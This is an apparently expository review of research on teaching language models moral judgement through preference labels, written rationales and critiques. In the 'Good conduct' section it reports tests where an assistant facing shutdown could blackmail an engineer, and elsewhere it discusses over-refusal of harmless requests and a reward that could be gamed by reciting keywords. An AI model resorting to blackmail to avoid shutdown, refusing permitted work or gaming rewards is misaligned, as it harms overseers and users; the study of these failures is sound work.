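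The reward models may have been part of the problem. For three of the approaches, they agreed with the labels on 64% to 86% of test pairs. For virtue ethics and justice, they scored the *rejected* justification higher in 71% and 94% of pairs. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues count this as success because the rejected justifications were more detailed, but the result looks at least as much like the familiar bias towards longer answers. The reward models also gave low scores even to good answers. The researchers suspect that Flan-T5-XL was too weak to improve under them, so a stronger model might have done better.

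However, fine-tuning on correct verdicts without reasons did work. This somewhat supports verdict-only feedback, though not pairwise comparisons. But the ETHICS scenarios are short and leave little to notice.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used the small Gemma 4, a newer model. They took 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, compared them in pairs, and was trained to write more like the winners. The researchers then tested it on three sets of unfamiliar cases.

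The trained model was much more decisive. Swapping the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3% before training. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But its moral judgement didn't improve. It sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, against 45.3%) and accepted a user's framing of a problem more often (7.5%, against 5.2%). Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

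This is a direct warning against treating stability as skill, because training made the model steadier but slightly worse. It is weaker evidence against preference labels from good raters, because the model itself was the judge and it compared the quality of arguments, not which act was right. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tested the trained judge on arguments that people had written, and it contradicted itself more often than before training when the order of the arguments changed.

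Training a model to follow a particular moral theory carries over to new cases more easily. In *MoralReason* (2025), researchers rewarded a small Qwen model for following a named theory, and it then reasoned in utilitarian or duty-based terms about unfamiliar dilemmas, even when the prompt mentioned no theory. The same training had little effect for virtue ethics, which the model already favoured. But following a theory does not ensure that a model notices what matters morally, since a utilitarian can overlook Ethan's thin children as easily as anyone else.

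### What the labels contributed

If a current assistant noticed the children, the unpaid work and the colleague's leave without any cue, its score would not show whether it had learned to do so from ordinary text, example answers, preference labels or, if its developers used them, written principles.

One way to separate them is to test the same model immediately before and after preference training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts* for the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen3 models express. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers changed the models' stances quickly. In one small Llama model, the neutral share of answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Preference training on two standard datasets usually changed their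 stances much less, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected replies in those datasets tended to take similar stances and differ mainly in style. They therefore made new pairs with one reply supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive reply was always the preferred one, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, barely changed it, probably because of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. So preference labels can change what a model expresses if the pairs contain the relevant contrast, but ordinary pairs often lack it.

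Researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about much larger models. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only learned to predict text, fine-tuned them on Google's example answers, and skipped the later training. These versions behaved much like the released ones on tests of alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating. The researchers don't extend the finding to other companies' models.

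These results make it harder to attribute a model's moral behaviour to preference labels, but example answers can pass on the influence of earlier labels. One of the datasets Bhatia and colleagues used for fine-tuning, WildChat, consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. They think GPT-3.5's cautious answers explain why the Llama model became so neutral. A model can therefore pick up habits that raters rewarded in another model without being trained on labels itself.

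Two other comparisons come closer to moral judgement. Samway and colleagues also tested public models before and after preference training. Afterwards, all of the models chose to save the larger group more often, while the larger models generally gave more duty-based reasons. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that the training that turns a model into an assistant often changed how strongly internal components responded to moral content, but hardly changed which components contributed most. That comparison covers all of this training, so it can't isolate the effect of the preference labels.

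None of these before-and-after comparisons tested whether a model notices more. A researcher could test this by giving the same model the baby-shower prompt before and after preference training, with and without the remark about the colleague's leave. If the labels had taught the model to notice more, the remark would change the invitation more after training than before.

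## What happens when reasons are added to comparisons

A rater who prefers baby-shower reply B could tell the developer why in a few seconds. She could tick "lets the colleague stay away" on a list, write a sentence explaining her choice, or suggest changes to improve reply A. Researchers have tried a version of each, but most of their tests involved mushrooms, trivia and drug molecules rather than moral cases. The results therefore mainly show how much faster a learner improves when someone tells it what mattered.

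### Asking which features mattered

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a game about gathering mushrooms. Each mushroom has six features, including colour, smell and weight, each with three possible values. A forager who picks a green mushroom over a brown one may like its colour or dislike the brown one's smell, and her choice doesn't show which.

In their method, she picks a mushroom, but she also compares the two feature by feature and describes in her own words what mattered. If she picks the green mushroom and mentions only colour, the program treats the other five features as irrelevant to her choice. It then swaps the values of those features between the two mushrooms in every combination and keeps the green one as her choice. If the mushrooms differ in all five, one label becomes 32.

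This produces separating pairs without anyone having to think up replies like C and D. The rater names what matters, and the program rules out everything else on its list.

When simulated foragers gave reasons for their choices, the reward model needed fewer comparisons to learn accurately than it did with plain labels, and the advantage was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. An experiment with 36 people gave similar results. Describing what mattered didn't take people significantly longer than just choosing, but with 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. A bigger limitation is that participants were reporting a scoring rule for tasty mushrooms that the researchers had just given them to read, which is much easier than working out why one invitation seems kinder than another.

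Treating whatever a rater leaves out as irrelevant is also risky in moral cases. Suppose she explains her choice of B by mentioning only the way out. The program could then move reply A's joke about sleepless nights into reply B and record that B still wins. But she may have left out the joke only because B didn't contain it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that swapping features is harder in text than in mushrooms, but even a perfect swap would have this problem.

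### Attaching a rationale to each pair

A rationale doesn't require a list of features. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a language model read a prompt, two replies and the verdict, and wrote an explanation of why the winner was better. The researchers then added a term to the loss used in DPO:

loss = usual preference loss − γ × ln P(rationale, given the prompt, both replies and the verdict)

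The first part makes the preferred reply more likely. The second makes the model more likely to produce the rationale when asked why that reply won, and γ sets how much the second part counts. The model doesn't see a rationale when it later answers a user, but learning to explain the choices is meant to change the same weights it uses to write replies.

On the Orca dataset, a model trained on labels alone needed about 9,000 pairs before GPT-4o preferred its answers to those of its starting version 60% of the time. With rationales added, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%.

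The rationales also made answers shorter. On Orca, the model trained on labels alone wrote answers more than five times as long as those of the model trained with rationales, even though the preferred replies in that dataset are shorter on average than the rejected ones. Many of the rationales included praise for conciseness. A sentence like "B is better because it gets to the point" gives the model information about length that the labels-only model had not learned from thousands of labels.

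Just and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales mattered by shuffling them, so that each pair had an explanation belonging to another. The model trained on the shuffled rationales won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the originals. When they instead reversed the meaning of the rationales, the resulting model won 10%. These comparisons don't show how either altered model would have done against one trained on labels alone, and learning to write irrelevant explanations might make a model's answers worse in general. But the comparisons do rule out the possibility that any extra text would have helped as much.

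They also found that general rationales, which praised qualities such as clarity, improved the model faster than detailed ones that referred to particular parts of the prompt and reply. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a rationale works by pointing to particular details. The researchers suggest that the model learns general qualities quickly because they recur from one pair to the next. "Be clear" is good advice for most of Orca, but few pairs call for advice like "notice that she has been away."

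### A verdict with a critique

A teacher often gives her reasons so that the pupil can try again. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, built a procedure around this, with the following loop:

1. A language model writes a first version of something, such as the code for a drawing of a unicorn.
2. It writes a new version, and an evaluator compares the two, picks the better one and explains how to improve it, for example by connecting the legs to the body.
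3. The model reads the critiques collected so far and revises the best version.
4. If the revision wins, it becomes the version to beat, and the collection of critiques starts afresh.

The model's weights never change. All the learning is in the text it reads.

In one test, the program designed molecules to bind to six proteins involved in disease. *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post by the same team, compares two candidates that score 5.0 and 4.2. The scores show only that the first is better overall, while the full feedback shows that it is more drug-like but binds less well because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that would strengthen binding. The fairly clear next step is to keep the first molecule's structure and add the amine.

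On average, the program needed 3.8 times fewer docking calls, which are simulated tests of binding, than REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning program for designing molecules. That would reduce 1,000 tests to about 260. But we can't attribute the whole reduction to the critiques, because the language model started with some knowledge of chemistry and received information about each protein and about similar known compounds. Giving the same language model the verdicts without the critiques would have been a cleaner test.

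Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect that critiques greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a program is improving a design that can vary in *d* independent directions. If each critique points even roughly the right way, the remaining error shrinks by a constant fraction per step, whatever *d* is. If the program tries designs at random and keeps the best of *N*, the error shrinks only in proportion to *N* to the power of −2/*d*. With 100 directions, halving the error takes about 2 to the power of 50 attempts, roughly a million billion.

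They call this model highly idealised, and random guessing is a weak baseline. Someone who changed one thing at a time and asked whether it helped would need far fewer attempts, and RLHF isn't random guessing either. The calculation shows why it is useful to know what to change, but it greatly exaggerates how badly a learner would do with only verdicts.

For the invitation, a critic might write, "Drop the deadline, because she may not want to explain why she isn't coming." The next draft would probably be better. But unless someone kept the critique, the assistant wouldn't have this lesson when it wrote a condolence note the next week. Some lessons can be kept as text, as in another of the tests, which used critiques to improve a set of instructions that the model then followed on new questions. One of those tasks was to protect users' privacy while consulting an outside model, which is about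 as close as the tests came to ethics. With GPT-4.1 mini, the critiques raised the score on this task from 78.6 to 85.7, but a rival method that also learns from written feedback reached 94.5.

### The same requests with and without explanations

A fairer test of reasons keeps the cases the same and changes only the explanations. Safety researchers have done this with requests that a model should refuse. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) studied why safety-trained models also refuse harmless requests that contain an alarming word, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?"

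They took 256 harmful requests and split each model answer into a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for refusing. They trained versions of the same models on the refusals, the reasons, or both, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions, and tested them on unfamiliar prompts. They also compared reasons that named the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") with reasons that could apply to almost anything ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal"). The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that each model answered, and the share of harmful prompts it answered on the test where the versions differed most.

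| Training answers contained | Harmless, Llama | Harmless, Mistral | Harmful, Llama | Harmful, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 46% | 55% | 2% | 1% |
| Refusal, then reasons | 40% | 52% | 2% | 0% |
| Reasons only | 65% | 76% | 6% | 6% |
| Reasons in general terms | 63% | 75% | 2% | 3% |
| Reasons naming the request | 75% | 84% | 5% | 8% |

Adding reasons after a stock refusal didn't help, and if anything it made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Removing the stock refusal did help, and moving it to the end of the answer produced much of the same benefit. Part of the problem, then, was that the models had learned to open with a stock refusal whenever a request contained a frightening word.

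The last two rows are the best evidence for adding reasons, because the answers differ mainly in whether they name what is wrong. Naming it raised the share of harmless prompts answered by 12 percentage points for Llama and 9 for Mistral. It also made both models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) likewise found that safety training with rationales reduced needless refusals. One model's score on harmless prompts rose from 0.71 to 0.90. But after another model was trained on rationales from an external source, one of its three scores for general ability fell from 0.66 to 0.07 and another fell from 0.60 to 0.00.

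These tests involve false alarms, where the wording looks dangerous but the request isn't. The baby-shower prompt does the opposite: it looks harmless but contains an understated remark that should make the writer careful. A model could become very good at telling false alarms from dangerous requests and still miss that remark.

In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge everyday moral situations, such as reminding a coworker who crashed into your car to pay for the repair. They trained some models to give only a judgement ("You should") and others to first name the value at stake, here fairness, or state a rule of thumb, such as that people should pay for damage they cause. At test time, the latter models had to produce these intermediate steps themselves.

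Naming the value roughly doubled the overlap between a Mistral model's judgements and the reference answers on one dataset, from 0.23 to 0.46, and raised it from 0.07 to 0.31 on another. Stating a rule helped just as much on the first dataset but slightly lowered the score on the second. The measure counts shared words, so the score depends partly on whether a model phrases its verdict as the dataset does. Liu and colleagues also found that the models still depended on having seen similar situations in training. This is a problem for morality because cases that raise the same issue can look quite different. Their dataset lists both throwing a child out of his own birthday party and hiding a marijuana habit from one's mother under respect for authority.

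### Good conduct and the reasons for it

The largest measured effect comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers tried to stop Claude models from doing terrible things in fictional tests. In one test, an assistant learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail him. The researchers generated thousands of similar temptations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on transcripts in which the assistant didn't give in.

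Training on good behaviour alone reduced the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts by the scores of the preference model used for RLHF at the time worked even less well, which the researchers attribute to the scores being a poor guide to good behaviour in such situations. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every transcript, but it more often explained why. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%.

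The instructions also promoted openness and deference to human decisions, so the two sets of transcripts may have differed in more than their explanations. A second experiment strengthens the case that reasons matter. In its training conversations, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice and Claude gave a considered answer, but the assistant faced no temptations itself. This dataset was much smaller and less like the test, yet it worked as well as the large set of temptations, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

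The quality of the advice was crucial. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each draft answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. The drafts already answered ethical questions and came from a model instructed to follow the principles, so discussing ethics evidently wasn't enough to keep misconduct low.

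It is less clear that Claude learned to notice anything new. Before the training, a model that chose blackmail often wrote that using the affair could be considered blackmail and called the situation "an ethical gray area". It had seen the morally relevant feature but given it too little weight. After the training, it rejected the same option as a coercive use of private information. This counts as an improvement in perceptual moral skill, which includes giving features proper weight, but spotting an opportunity for blackmail takes little perception.

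Some improvements had nothing to do with reasons. Giving the assistant a list of tools it didn't need and varying its instructions also made safety training carry over better to the tests, which fits the earlier argument for varied cases.

### What the developers are aiming for

Anthropic had made explanations part of its official approach before it published these results. In January 2026, it released a constitution for Claude that replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and it uses this constitution in training. Anthropic kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, it asks Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight, and explains that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

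OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for how OpenAI's models should behave. When OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, it argued that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter. This statement describes what OpenAI hopes to do and is not evidence that such methods work.

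Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution survived later reinforcement learning. But the documents also described Claude's character and the stories showed good conduct, so we can't tell from this result how much the explanations contributed. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

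### Invented, guessed and recited reasons

People may make up their reasons after choosing. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On some trials, the next page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. Participants didn't object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

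This result casts doubt on plain labels as well as rationales, because people who don't notice that their verdict has been reversed may not have held it very firmly. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. Some of their explanations described the answer they had originally picked, even though they hadn't reported the switch, so not all the reasons were invented. The experiment shows that people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make, but not that their reasons are false when nobody has tricked them.

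Replacing the raters with language models doesn't solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had actually rejected. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but one of those nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted it 52% of the time when its earlier reasoning was no longer in its context. Most of the models changed their choice when explicitly pressured to do so.

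Another weakness of rationales that a machine writes for someone else's verdict is that they are guesses. The model that wrote them for Just and colleagues was given the winning reply but not the rater's reasons. Their defence is that the guesses improved the results anyway, which is reasonable if the aim is clearer answers. But the judge was another language model, which may favour the same qualities as the model that wrote the rationales. For the baby-shower pair, a model might write that B won because it was "more detailed and thoughtful". A developer who trained on that sentence would be teaching the assistant to write longer invitations. As with the features that GPT-4o inferred from labels, better results don't show that the guesses were right.

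A model might also learn to recite good reasons without being guided by them. The reward used in *MoralReason* to train a model to follow a named moral theory could encourage this. The model earned 3 points for choosing the action the theory favoured and lost 1 for choosing the other. It also earned 0.3 points for each word it used from a list associated with the theory, up to a maximum of 2 points. The researchers point out that this bonus could never make the wrong action score higher than the right one, since a wrong action could earn at most 1 point. But a right action could earn up to 5 points instead of 3 if the model used the listed words, whether or not they had anything to do with its choice. The researchers didn't train a version without the bonus, so we can't tell whether rewarding the vocabulary helped.

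There is some evidence on both sides of this objection. According to *Introspective Coupling* (2026), small models without special training explained their own behaviour correctly only 14% to 18% of the time, on tasks that included judging personal conflicts. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), training models to list the words that had supported their answers made their explanations more faithful, including in other formats. But a faithful explanation can still reveal a bad reason. For example, a model could accurately report that it chose B for its length without having learned anything about tact.

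To test whether models were merely reciting the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues compared what the models could recall about it with how they behaved. Encouragingly, models that recalled more also resorted to blackmail less often. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so something they had learned about Claude hadn't fully become their own view, or at least not the view they expressed.

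### Whether a written reason points at anything

Captions did not help people learn to classify rocks until researchers linked the words to the relevant parts of the picture. Most rationales for language models lack such links. A rater can write "B is kinder, given her situation", and training will make that sentence more likely, but nothing links "her situation" to the words about the leave.

Feedback Descent comes closer to a teacher's correction, because a critic can name the faulty part of a draft and the model can change it immediately. Peng and colleagues' raters also identify specific features, but only from an existing list. Kim and Kim probably measured the strongest effect of something similar to this, finding that it helped to say "counterfeiting money" instead of "this kind of behavior". But their explanation repeated what the user had openly asked for, so the model didn't have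 to find a detail that a careless reader would miss.

A developer could ask raters to mark the words in the prompt that affected their choice, and then check the marks. Suppose a rater picks reply B and highlights "since she came back from leave in the spring". The developer deletes those words and, some days later, shows the rater the same two replies again. If the rater now prefers A, the model can learn from the two labels that the remark matters. If the rater still prefers B, the highlighted words were probably not the reason, and the rater may just like gentle invitations.
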